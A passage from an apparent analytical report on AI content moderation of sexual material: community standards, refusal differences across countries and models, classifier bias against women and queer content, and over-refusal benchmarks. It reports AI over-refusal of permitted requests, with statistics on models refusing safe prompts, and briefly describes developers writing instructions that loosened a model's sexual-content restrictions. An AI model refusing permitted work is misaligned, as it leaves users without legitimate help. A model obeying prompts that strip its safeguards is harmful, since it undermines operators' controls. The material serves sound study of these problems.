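Congress cannot take away First Amendment protection by redefining obscenity. *Miller* treats patent offensiveness as a necessary part of obscenity, so if the bill passed, the courts would have to decide whether a definition without it is constitutional. Lee introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and U.S. Congress records show a House bill with the same title on the same day. In June 2026 the page *Interstate Obscenity Definition Act* (2025) on the bill-tracking site LegiList still listed referral to a committee as the Senate bill's latest action, so the courts may never need to decide the question.

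### Ways to learn what a community accepts

A company that wants its system to apply a community's standard needs evidence of what that standard is. The most direct method is a survey, but people respond to written descriptions differently than they react to the material itself. They also may not answer honestly, like many of Fix's students.

Local labellers can look at the actual images or passages, which avoids the first of these problems. Cost is the main obstacle. A company would need around 400 randomly chosen people to estimate the share of a county's adults who accept an item to within about 5 percentage points. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so a complete local map would take about 1.2 million labellers. Covering other countries or repeating the survey as tastes changed would take more.

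Behavioural data, such as search records, cost less and reveal habits that people hide from interviewers. But a few people can produce a high total. In a town of 10,000 adults, 500 people who each search for a kind of explicit video 20 times a month produce 10,000 searches, an average of one per adult, even though 95 per cent of the adults never searched for it. People may also watch something in private and sincerely believe that shops should not sell it. Search records are therefore better evidence of what a community tolerates than of what it finds acceptable, the distinction that divided the Texas and Colorado courts.

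The cheapest option is to ask a language model what the people of a community would say. Researchers call these simulated respondents "silicon samples". No study described here has tested them on obscenity, but two have tested models on whether conduct is "reasonable", another standard that refers to ordinary people.

### What the reasonableness studies found

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments, using language models in place of people, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. He treated each new session as a separate participant and randomly assigned it to one version of a scenario. Because sessions shared no memory, a model could not adjust its answer to one version to fit its answer to another.

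The models reproduced several patterns that law textbooks would not predict. Like the human participants, they judged carelessness more by what other people normally do than by the costs and benefits of a precaution. They also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair. Arbel suggests that judges could use such simulations as a kind of dictionary of lay opinion. The simulations would also help people who cannot afford a mock jury, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

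He also found that the models were better at identifying what matters to people than at estimating how much it matters. They overestimated some effects and underestimated others. This is a serious weakness for applying a taste-based standard, because a model might correctly rank version 12 of the bedroom scene as more offensive to people than version 9 and still put the community's limit at version 5 or version 18.

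Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared people's answers with models' answers. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them for the "reasonable" amount for each of 25 things, such as the length of a police traffic stop or the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked the other half for the "ideal" amount. They put the "reasonable" questions to 26 models from six companies, 20 times each.

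Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly tracked human judgment. For most questions, the middle of the models' answers fell within the range of the human answers. But the overall distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of the gaps were large.

| Question | Human median | Model median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
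| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |

The researchers chose these examples to show that the models favoured governments and companies more than people did, so the table overstates the typical gap. Still, the detention figures are hard to reconcile with their statement that no median was "wildly divergent". A model that allowed nine times as much explicitness as a community accepts would not represent that community.

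The models also agreed with one another more than people did. Nearly all of them answered 24 hours for a landlord's notice, which treats a standard as though it were a rule. Patel and colleagues report the typical distance from the median for 22 of the questions. The distance was smaller for the models than for the people on 13 questions, the same on four and larger on five. One of those five was immigrant detention, where the typical distance was 60 days for the models and 8 days for the people.

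This narrow spread would matter in an obscenity case, because a court or company also needs to know how much people disagree. If 52 per cent of a community objects to a scene and every simulated respondent objects, the simulation has the right majority but hides an almost even split. However, Patel and colleagues measured only the models' default answers. Asking the models to answer as different residents of a town might produce more variety, though not necessarily accurately.

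The researchers turned each group's answers to the 25 questions into a profile and measured how closely the models' profiles matched it. The match was closer for men than for women, for white people than for others, for people aged 45 or over than for younger people, and for four-year college graduates than for people with less education.

These differences were consistent across the companies' models but small. On the researchers' figures, a randomly drawn match score for the graduates would be higher than one for the less educated group about 57 per cent of the time, and a score for men would be higher than one for women about 53 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The results were statistically significant partly because the researchers drew thousands of random combinations from the answers of about 250 people, and more draws can make even a trivial difference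 significant. The human groups themselves differed significantly on only three of the 25 questions.

The study's limits matter more for obscenity than for some other uses. Every answer was a number, the questions gave almost no context, and the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, were told not to give reasoning. "Reasonable" also partly describes an ideal, which makes it closer to the value part of the *Miller* test than to the parts about what a community accepts. People who largely agree about traffic stops may also be much more sharply divided over a sex scene, for example by age or religion.

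A direct test would show the same scenes to adults in two very different counties and ask a model to predict each county's answers. The model's predictions would need to differ between the counties in the same direction as the adults' answers, and by about the same amount. The model could fail by predicting the same answers for Las Vegas and rural Mississippi, which would ignore the community, or by exaggerating the difference between them, which would be stereotyping.

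### Whether a good simulation would be enough

In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that even an accurate simulation of public opinion should not settle what the law means. They consider a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". Researchers have asked models what share of the public would call a bicycle or an ambulance a vehicle, and the models' estimates correlated significantly with a survey of 2,800 people. Pruss and Allen accept that such estimates could become very good. They object that deciding what the sign forbids involves a value judgement, and that polling the public, real or simulated, does not give a judge democratic authority to make it.

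The objection is weaker for obscenity, because *Miller* expressly requires jurors to apply the community's standards, which makes the community's opinion part of the legal question. But the law also gives that question to jurors, who come from the community, see the material and argue with one another before they vote. A defendant can question them before the trial. A simulation predicts their opinions without any of these steps. It would be easier to defend as one piece of evidence for the jury, alongside a survey, than as a replacement for the jury.

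If a private company tells users that its content policy reflects "community standards", they can reasonably ask which community it consulted and how, even though the company does not need democratic authority to set the policy.

### How models' refusals differ between countries

AI systems already respond differently to people in different places, but not necessarily because anyone has measured local standards. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues wrote 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate and other dangerous subjects. They translated them into 13 languages and sent a selection to 15 models. For the models available online, they used virtual private networks to make the requests appear to come from 12 countries. They collected more than 700,000 replies.

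They counted outright refusals separately from what they call soft moderation, such as evasions, long disclaimers and changes of subject. Models refused sexual content most often, about 22 per cent of the time. Refusals and soft moderation together came to 42 per cent for sexual content, 17 per cent for politics and 13 per cent for religion. The soft category is so broad that it includes a reply that simply disagrees with the statement that gay people are a burden on society. Many people would call that reply an answer, so the refusal rate is the more useful figure.

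Models applied some form of moderation to 34 per cent of Zulu prompts, compared with 28 per cent of German prompts and 22 per cent of Portuguese ones. German prompts drew the most outright refusals, and Zulu prompts the most soft moderation. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on little Zulu and are more cautious when uncertain, or that they mistake fragments of harmless Zulu words for forbidden ones. If either explanation is right, the extra caution results from the models' poor handling of Zulu and is not evidence that Zulu speakers have stricter tastes.

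The differences between locations are harder to interpret. Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33 per cent, compared with an average of about 30. But only three of the eight online models were available there, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the highest rate of all the models tested. Russia's figure may therefore reflect which companies serve the country more than how any model treats Russians.

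A comparison within one model avoids this problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the statements about German politics more than 50 per cent of the time when the request came from India, compared with about 35 per cent for Germany and about 29 per cent for Brazil. The researchers could not afford to repeat each request several times, so some of this gap may be random variation, though the gap is large. When they instead wrote a location into the prompt of Qwen 2.5, which they ran on their own computers, its moderation rate did not change significantly.

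The choice of model often mattered more than the country. On the statements about sexuality written for Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54 per cent of its replies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moderated 7 per cent. That set contained five statements, repeated across languages and locations, so other questions might produce a different gap. The models all date from early 2025 or before. But the results suggest that a German user's experience depended heavily on which company's product they chose, which has little to do with what Germans accept.

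### The prosecution of Alien Chat's makers

National differences in obscenity law can lead to arrests, which are much more serious than refused requests. Yicai's *大模型被调成小黄文生成器，AI“聊黄”正滋生灰产* (2026) describes Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app whose users created characters and talked to them. It had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and took in more than 3.6 million yuan. Police arrested the people behind it in 2024 because a large share of the chats contained sexual descriptions.

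In September 2025 a Shanghai district court convicted two defendants of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. According to the judgment, they wrote instructions that loosened the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. They appealed, and a higher court held hearings in January and May 2026 but had not ruled by 12 June.

The case raises two questions that rarely arose under older obscenity law. It is unclear how far the conversations harmed public morals, since each was between one user and a program. It is also unclear who produced the text, since the user asked for it, the model wrote it and the developers set the conditions. The trial court held the developers responsible. Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid human-like chat services from spreading obscene material and ban virtual partners for minors.

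American companies, by contrast, have moved towards allowing more sexual content for adults, as OpenAI did when it announced plans for erotica. Developers in China might go to prison for offering sexual conversations that a company in the United States sells as a feature, so averaging the two countries' standards would not satisfy both.

### One standard, many standards or the strictest

A company with users in many places can apply one standard everywhere, adapt the standard to each community, or apply the strictest community's standard to all of them. Suppose three communities accept the bedroom scene up to versions 6, 11 and 16 of the twenty. The table shows what each choice would do, with the single global standard set at version 11.

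| Policy | Community that accepts up to 6 | Community that accepts up to 11 | Community that accepts up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global standard | sees 5 versions it rejects | matches | loses 5 versions it accepts |
| Local standards | matches | matches | matches |
| Strictest everywhere | matches | loses 5 versions it accepts | loses 10 versions it accepts |

A global standard is the easiest to publish, test and predict. A novelist who moves from Ohio to France gets the same answers, and the company does not need to know where anyone is. It can also protect people whose neighbours are intolerant, such as a gay reader in a town that considers any gay love story indecent. But someone has to set that standard. If the company relies on its model's default judgment, the reasonableness study suggests the result may lean slightly towards the views of older, educated white men.

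Local standards look best in the table because the table assumes that the company knows each community's limit. In practice, the company would have to estimate thousands of limits with the imperfect methods described above, and the majority's limit would still apply to the minority in each place. Enforcing local standards is easier than in 2002, when Kennedy could say that a web publisher had no practical way to choose an audience by location. Lipphardt and colleagues found AI companies refusing service to whole countries. But they also used VPNs to appear to be in 12 countries and reach the models available there, without leaving their institute, so a determined user could probably choose a more permissive standard the same way.

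A community also does not have to be a place. Thomas noted in *Ashcroft* that the law does not require a precise geographic area, and the FCC asks what is acceptable for the broadcast medium. The adults who join a forum for erotic fiction are a more useful community than the residents of a county, because they chose the forum and can leave it. Defining a community by shared choice works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users have little in common.

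Applying the strictest standard everywhere gives a company the most legal safety, which is a strong argument when the penalty is prison. The company also doesn't have to locate its users. But each new community it serves can only tighten the limit for everyone else. If each of 50 communities independently had a 2 per cent chance of condemning a particular novel, the chance that at least one would condemn it is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). This is the reverse of Alan Miller's unanimity method, since one community's objection is enough to block the novel everywhere.

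A company can limit this effect by enforcing each country's legal bans only within that country and applying a single standard of its own elsewhere. China's criminal law would then not determine what a novelist in Nevada can write with a chatbot's help. The company would still have to decide how explicit the novelist's brothel scene may be, and it couldn't settle that by consulting Nevada's law or averaging its users' opinions.

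## Who bears the wrong decisions

Whatever standard a company chooses, its systems will sometimes block material that the standard permits. A low overall error rate can hide that most of these mistakes affect certain kinds of material, such as pictures of women or stories about gay couples.

### Two ways to test for fairness

One test compares how often a system wrongly blocks material about different groups. Researchers take only the items the standard permits and calculate the share blocked for each group. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) divide each group's share by the share for all permitted items. A result of 2 means the system wrongly blocks material about that group twice as often as permitted material in general.

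The other test uses matched pairs that differ only in who is shown or who is speaking, and counts how often the verdict changes.

Overall accuracy cannot replace either test. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 photographs of women and 1,000 of men, and the policy permits 900 of each.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and allowed | 805 | 880 |
| Permitted but blocked | 95 | 20 |
| Forbidden and blocked | 95 | 20 |
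| Forbidden but allowed | 5 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of permitted photographs blocked | 10.6% | 2.2% |

The classifier is equally accurate for photographs of women and men, but it is nearly five times as likely to block a permitted photograph if it shows a woman. The accuracy figures are equal because it also misses most of the forbidden photographs of men. Checking only the blocked photographs would not reveal the problem either, because half of them are mistakes in both groups (95 of 190 for women and 20 of 40 for men).

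Unequal error rates do not prove that a classifier responds to a person's sex. If the permitted photographs of women include more swimwear, a classifier that responds only to bare skin will block more of them. Testing matched pairs that differ only in the person's sex avoids this problem. Such pairs are much easier to make with text, where a researcher can change a name and a few pronouns, than with photographs.

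The first test also doesn't check whether the standard is fair. If the standard treats two groups differently, a system that follows it perfectly still passes, because it never blocks material the standard permits.

### Women's and men's chests

Meta's nudity policy has been a well-known example of such a standard. According to Popular Science's *Facebook and Instagram might revamp their nudity policies*, the policy "prohibits images containing female nipples other than in specified circumstances", such as breastfeeding. Even a classifier that applied this rule with complete consistency would remove a topless woman's beach photograph and leave up a topless man's.

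Two rulings by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, show how this policy worked. The first concerned an Instagram post about breast cancer. A copy of the decision on CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law, describes eight photographs of symptoms with labels such as "ripples" and "clusters". Five showed uncovered female nipples. A nudity classifier removed the post even though the policy made an exception for breast cancer awareness. Meta restored it after the Board selected the case, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*.

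The Board ruled in 2021 that the removal had broken Facebook's policy. It recommended telling users when a machine had made the decision, letting them appeal to a person in certain cases, and improving the detection of text on images. In this case the text was the best evidence that the exception applied. A similar post about breast cancer in men would not have needed an exception, so the policy exposed women to mistakes that men did not face.

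The second ruling concerned the policy itself. In 2021 and 2022, an American couple who identify as transgender and non-binary posted pictures of themselves bare-chested, with their nipples covered. Meta removed both posts, and the Oversight Board overturned the removals in 2023. The Board found that the removals broke Meta's own standards, but it also objected to the policy's distinction between male and female bodies. It said that reviewers had to make "rapid and subjective assessments of sex and gender" (Euronews, 2023). Even with a seemingly clear rule, such as a ban on female nipples, a reviewer who sees only a picture may have to guess whether it applies.

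Fstoppers' *Understanding Instagram's Oversight Board Decision to Allow Nipples* reports that the Board cited a study in which 22 per cent of Instagram's removals of images of women's bodies were mistakes. Like a check of only the blocked photographs in the example, this figure does not show how many permitted pictures of women Instagram removed, or whether it wrongly removed pictures of men less often.

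Meta gave two reasons for its policy, both based more on harm than on taste. It wanted to keep out nude pictures of underage girls and pictures shared without consent, and a reviewer cannot tell from a bare breast whether the person is 17 or 18. Reviewers cannot tell this from a boy's chest either, so the defence also depends on the assumption that people are more likely to treat a bare female chest as sexual.

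Other defenders rely on that assumption directly. They argue that if most people in a community see a woman's bare chest as sexual and a man's as ordinary, a system that ignored the difference would not be applying the community's standard. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether image-moderation models can adapt to different policies, includes one such policy, "Strict Puritan / Family Safe", which blocks exposed female nipples, swimwear and deep kissing, with no exception for art or education. For these defenders, the developer's job is to apply the policy accurately, and anyone who considers it unfair should argue with the community that chose it.

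This argument describes community standards correctly, but it could justify much more than a policy on nipples. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021) notes that China bans the portrayal of same-sex romance in television shows. A town offended only by kisses between men could defend a similar ban as a reflection of local opinion. Defenders of the nipple policy can reply that women are about half of any community and may support the policy, whereas gay people are nearly always outvoted. That is a real difference, but it makes the policy's fairness depend on what women think of it, which a survey of the average person would not measure.

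### Errors on ordinary photographs

Image classifiers also treat women and men differently when nobody in the picture is nude. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) examined how often classifiers wrongly label safe photographs "not safe for work". They tested three classifiers that other researchers had used to filter datasets or generated images. One was a conventional image classifier, and the other two used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text.

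The photographs came from two public collections, one gathered automatically from the web and the other showing common objects and scenes. Human annotators had recorded the apparent sex of the people shown. Leu and colleagues treated every photograph as safe, so they counted every flag as a mistake.

| Classifier | Women, web photographs | Men, web photographs | Women, common scenes | Men, common scenes |
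|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier was about 28 times as likely to flag a web photograph of women as one of men. The study's total for this classifier includes about 40 more flagged images than the separate rates for women and men account for, but even if all of them showed men, the ratio would still be about 15. CLIP-distance flagged women and men at almost the same rate on the common scenes, so a large difference between the sexes is not inevitable.

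Clothing probably does not explain the whole gap, although the photographs were not matched pairs and the web collection may have included more revealing pictures of women. When Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of each image influenced CLIP-classifier, they found that it relied mainly on faces. In one picture, it relied on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. Several men whose pictures the classifiers flagged looked feminine or gender-nonconforming, which suggests that transgender people may also face more mistakes, though the study did not measure this.

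Some errors fell more often on groups that do not usually face discrimination. CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4 per cent of web photographs of lighter-skinned people, compared with 1.9 per cent for darker-skinned people. It also flagged 12.3 per cent of photographs of people aged 15 to 29 and none of people aged 65 or over. CLIP-distance flagged 9.1 per cent of photographs of children, many of them babies in nappies or without clothes. It also wrongly flagged images of doughnuts and sausages as sexual.

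Leu and colleagues had no reliable set of forbidden images, so they could not measure how many each classifier missed. The errors they did find can have practical effects. CLIP-distance, the safety checker supplied with one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, replaced any picture it flagged with a black one.

### Errors on paintings and other art

Nude art is a harder case because the classifier has to distinguish permitted nudity from forbidden nudity. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three other public classifiers on 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had removed, 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They assumed that platforms should permit all the artworks, which a strict community would dispute.

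| Classifier | Removed artworks flagged | WikiArt female nudes flagged | WikiArt male nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones, but the gaps were much smaller than CLIP-classifier's gap on ordinary photographs. OpenNSFW2's rates for the two sexes were the closest to equal, but it flagged more than a third of both. Private Detector flagged art least often, but missed over a quarter of the pornography. Comparisons between groups therefore need to report error rates as well as the gap between them.

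All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt images, and 93 per cent of these showed at least one woman. But the collection contained four times as many female nudes as male ones, so women would appear in about 80 per cent of the flagged pictures even if sex made no difference.

The classifiers also flagged some artists' work more often than others'. All three flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Riccio and colleagues interpret this as a bias against certain styles. Serebriakova had the most flagged works of any artist in the collection, so chance may explain part of the difference. But a painter whose style triggers a classifier could lose work repeatedly.

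Riccio and colleagues got better results on art with a later kind of system, CLIP, which they used to compare each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Porn". This method accepted 84.7 per cent of the removed artworks and 97.9 per cent of the WikiArt nudes, but caught only 82.8 per cent of the pornography. They combined the results for male and female nudes, so it is unclear whether the method also narrowed the gap between the sexes. Neither audit covered the general-purpose models that companies can now give a written policy, and those models may behave quite differently.

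### What word lists removed from training data

Unequal filtering can also affect what a language model learns. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models. Its creators had left out every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, including "porn" and "sex". The list was originally made to stop a search engine from suggesting offensive words. A computer can apply this rule with perfect consistency, but the rule may exclude a page about same-sex marriage law along with the pornography.

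Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 excluded pages by subject and found that only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be excluded than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample checked by hand, 22 per cent of the excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind of material the filter was meant to remove. These percentages do not show what share of all harmless pages about gay people the filter excluded.

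The word list excluded 42 per cent of pages that a statistical model classified as African American English and 32 per cent of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those classified as white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues did not separate harmless pages from offensive ones in this comparison, so these rates do not show how many exclusions were wrong. Still, a word can be a slur in one group and a friendly form of address in another, and a word list excludes pages with either use.

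Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied the same word list and several newer filters to samples of web pages from August 2024. They looked for sentences that named people listed in Wikidata, a public database, which they used to identify each person's sex and origin. The word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, it removed 3.0 per cent of mentions of women and 1.6 per cent of mentions of men.

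Part of this gap may reflect real differences in the text. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, though not among the most common in the full sample. But a sentence can name a pornographic actor without being pornographic, and Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check how many of the removed sentences were harmless.

The newer toxicity classifiers removed far fewer mentions. Google's Perspective removed 0.13 per cent for Western women and 0.11 per cent for Western men. Another classifier, profanity-check, removed 0.89 per cent for Western women and 0.21 per cent for Western men, a more unequal ratio than the word list's, even though it removed less overall. Nobody outside the companies can say which pattern applies to most current models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers had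 become less open about their filters and most did not release the code needed to reproduce them.

### Matched requests about men and women

Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services, including OpenAI's and Google's, on text about nine groups. The services were more likely to wrongly flag text about seven of the groups, including both women and men, than other text. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. For example, the services tended to flag text about disability as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as hateful.

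Matched requests allow a more direct comparison between the sexes. In *Gender and content bias in Large Language Models*, Balestri (2025) tested GPT-4o in June 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental in January 2025, sending each request 30 times. Three pairs of sexual requests referred to a man in one version and a woman in the other.

| Pair of sexual requests | GPT-4o: man | GPT-4o: woman | Gemini 2.0: man | Gemini 2.0: woman |
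|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% accepted | 7% accepted | 60% accepted | 57% accepted |
| Second | 33% | 20% | 93% | 23% |
| Third | 23% | 0% | 27% | 7% |

Gemini almost eliminated the gap in the first pair, where it accepted 18 requests about a man and 17 about a woman. But its gap in the second pair was 70 percentage points, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. Across the three pairs, the average gap was 39 points for GPT-4o and 31 for Gemini. Balestri's own averages show a larger improvement, but they include requests about violence, where Gemini narrowed the gap mainly by accepting more requests about violence against women. He rightly doubts that this is progress.

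These models came from different companies, so the results do not show that either company's models became fairer over time. A company may have good reason to refuse explicit requests like the ones tested, but if it refuses one about a woman, it needs a reason to accept the same request about a man.

Models can also wrongly allow more requests about some groups than about others. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found some evidence that an image generator's refusals of sexualized requests about girls varied with the girls' race.

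### Same-sex and opposite-sex romance

Several studies suggest that models respond differently depending on sexual orientation, but they do not test whether a model refuses a love scene between two women more often than the same scene between a woman and a man. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model it tested produced harmful text most readily when the text targeted heterosexual people. Refusing to insult gay people protects them, so this result does not show that the models would also refuse to write about gay relationships.

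In *QueerGen*, Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026) varied whether a sentence marked its subject as queer and asked models to complete it. They measured the wording of the completions, not refusals. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) found that language which assumes everyone is straight could also trigger safety mechanisms, so any bias may run in both directions. In Yu and colleagues' study of books, models mentioned LGBTQ+ themes in 24.6 per cent of answers about challenged books and 1.0 per cent of answers about the others. The difference probably reflects which books people challenge at least as much as any bias in the models.

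Most of the evidence from users describes what they have experienced or fear. In the survey *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), non-binary people were more likely than men or women to report that TikTok had removed or suppressed their posts. The survey could not establish which removals were mistakes. Half of the men who reported a removal said it involved content some people might find offensive. *Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants examined an imagined classifier for "sexually explicit" images. They worried that it would associate queer bodies with sexual deviancy regardless of context, and asked whose norms the definition reflected.

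*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) analysed requests queer artists sent to DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. The generator accepted 1,691 and rejected 401. Words such as "erotic" and "kink" made rejection more likely, but so did "body" and "fingers". The study had no matching requests from or about straight people, so it cannot show whether the artists fared worse than others would have.

A proper test would compare how often the model refuses love scenes that the company's policy permits when each scene is written with a man and a woman, with two women, and with two men. The researcher would not need to know users' sexual orientation, which platforms often do not record. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10 and 15 per cent, the researcher would need about 680 scenes of each kind. The scenes should come from many stories, because repeating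 one scene 680 times would show only how the model treats that scene.

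## Over-refusal and chilling effects

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking what the standard, properly applied, permits, as when a chatbot refuses a writer's request for a love scene that its maker's policy allows. Researchers can measure it by sending a model permitted requests. A chilling effect occurs when people give up permitted expression because they fear a penalty or refusal, or cannot predict one. If the writer decides that love scenes must be forbidden and stops asking for them, the loss is larger and much harder to count, because unsent requests don't appear in the company's logs.

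### Uncertainty and unequal costs

American lawyers developed the idea of a chilling effect to criticize laws. Youn (2013) defines a First Amendment chilling effect as government action indirectly deterring a speaker from exercising free speech rights. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, explains how this can happen even when a law forbids only speech that the state may punish.

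Prosecutors, judges and juries make mistakes, so a bookseller who sells a lawful book still risks punishment, and a vague standard increases that risk. Because a conviction would hurt the bookseller far more than a lost sale, even a small risk can be enough to keep the book off the shelf. Fear of punishment is supposed to deter sales of obscene books, but it also deters sales of lawful books that resemble them. Schauer concluded that the law should lean towards permitting speech, since some errors are unavoidable and the First Amendment treats wrongly suppressing speech as worse than wrongly permitting it.

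Suppose a bookseller would make $500 from a novel and expects a prosecution to cost $20,000. Selling it makes financial sense only if the chance of prosecution is below 2.5 per cent (500 / 20,000). Suppose also that the courts would uphold convictions only from version 15 of the bedroom scene upwards, but the chance of prosecution reaches 2.5 per cent at version 7. The shop will then refuse to stock versions 7 to 14, even though they are lawful. Readers who wanted those books also lose out, but the bookseller has no financial reason to consider their loss.

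The 66 ABC stations that refused to carry *Saving Private Ryan* in 2004 behaved much like this bookseller. Their case is unusually good evidence of a chilling effect because we know which stations refused and why, and the FCC later ruled that the film was permitted.

### The same calculation inside a company

A company that runs a chatbot also has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose that wrongly answering a request harms the company 19 times as much as wrongly refusing one. If *p* is the probability that answering would violate the company's policy, the expected harm is 19*p* from answering and 1 − *p* from refusing. Refusing does less expected harm when 19*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 5 per cent.

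The following table applies this threshold to 750 invented requests near the line, all of which the company refuses.

| Chance of a violation | Requests refused | Real violations | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 400 | 24 | 376 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Total | 750 | 159 | 591 |

About 79 per cent of these refusals are mistakes, but the company would do worse by answering even the safest group. Answering it would allow 24 violations, a loss of 456 units (24 × 19), while refusing it produces 376 wrong refusals, a loss of 376 units. A high share of refusals near the line can therefore be mistaken even when the calculation is sound and the model estimates risk perfectly.

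The ratio of 19 is much easier to defend for instructions that could help someone build a weapon than for a love scene that some readers would find tasteless. At a ratio of 3, the threshold rises to 25 per cent, so the company would refuse only the last two groups, and 55 of those 150 refusals would be mistakes. Companies may also choose a higher ratio than the public would, because they get the bad publicity from an offensive answer, while the novelist suffers most of the loss from a refusal.

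Criminal law, by contrast, traditionally treats a false conviction as worse than a false acquittal. *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle* describes the principle as telling courts to minimize false convictions even if that means more errors overall. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, minimizing expected harm requires a 91 per cent probability of guilt to convict. But the article objects to justifying the principle this way, because comparing the harm of errors in individual cases is a poor basis for designing a whole system.

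The 5 per cent calculation has the same weakness. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, modelled a legal system in which a lower burden of proof deters harmful acts but also discourages useful ones. The best rule differed greatly from one based only on the probability that the accused did the act. Similarly, a company that sets its threshold one request at a time counts the permitted requests it refuses, but not those that users stop sending because they expect a refusal.

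The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* discussed a safeguard on AI research that affected only 0.03 per cent of queries. It argued that if users worried about the safeguard in a hypothetical 3 per cent of queries, the worry would do more damage than the safeguard itself.

Some companies openly accept extra refusals in return for safety. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it had chosen a "wider safety margin" against cyberattacks. Its classifiers would therefore still block some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch. A successful cyberattack can do serious damage, so we can infer little from this choice about how wide a margin a company should allow around indecency.

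### XSTest and OR-Bench

Research on over-refusal grew out of complaints that chatbots reacted to alarming words in harmless questions. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as figures of speech ("How do I make my wife explode with laughter?"), definitions and questions about video games. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, written by slightly changing the safe ones, so "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Like other matched pairs, these prompts show when a model treats every request the same way.

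Human readers classified every answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal or compliance. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6 per cent. Removing those instructions reduced the figures to 14 and 15.6 per cent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 per cent, mostly questions about private details of fictional characters.

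On XSTest, one version of a Mistral model refused to help a film director blow up a fake hospital, even though the question stated the artistic context. But none of the test's ten types of safe prompt was specifically about art or sex. The prompts were also meant to be clearly safe, so XSTest measures mistakes that can't be blamed on vague standards, not how a model handles borderline cases such as version 9 of the bedroom scene.

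Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to be a larger and harder test. They had Mixtral, a lightly restricted model, write harmful prompts in ten categories and then rewrite each as five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were safe, which left 80,000 supposedly safe prompts. Cui and colleagues also selected about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused, and kept 600 harmful prompts as a check.

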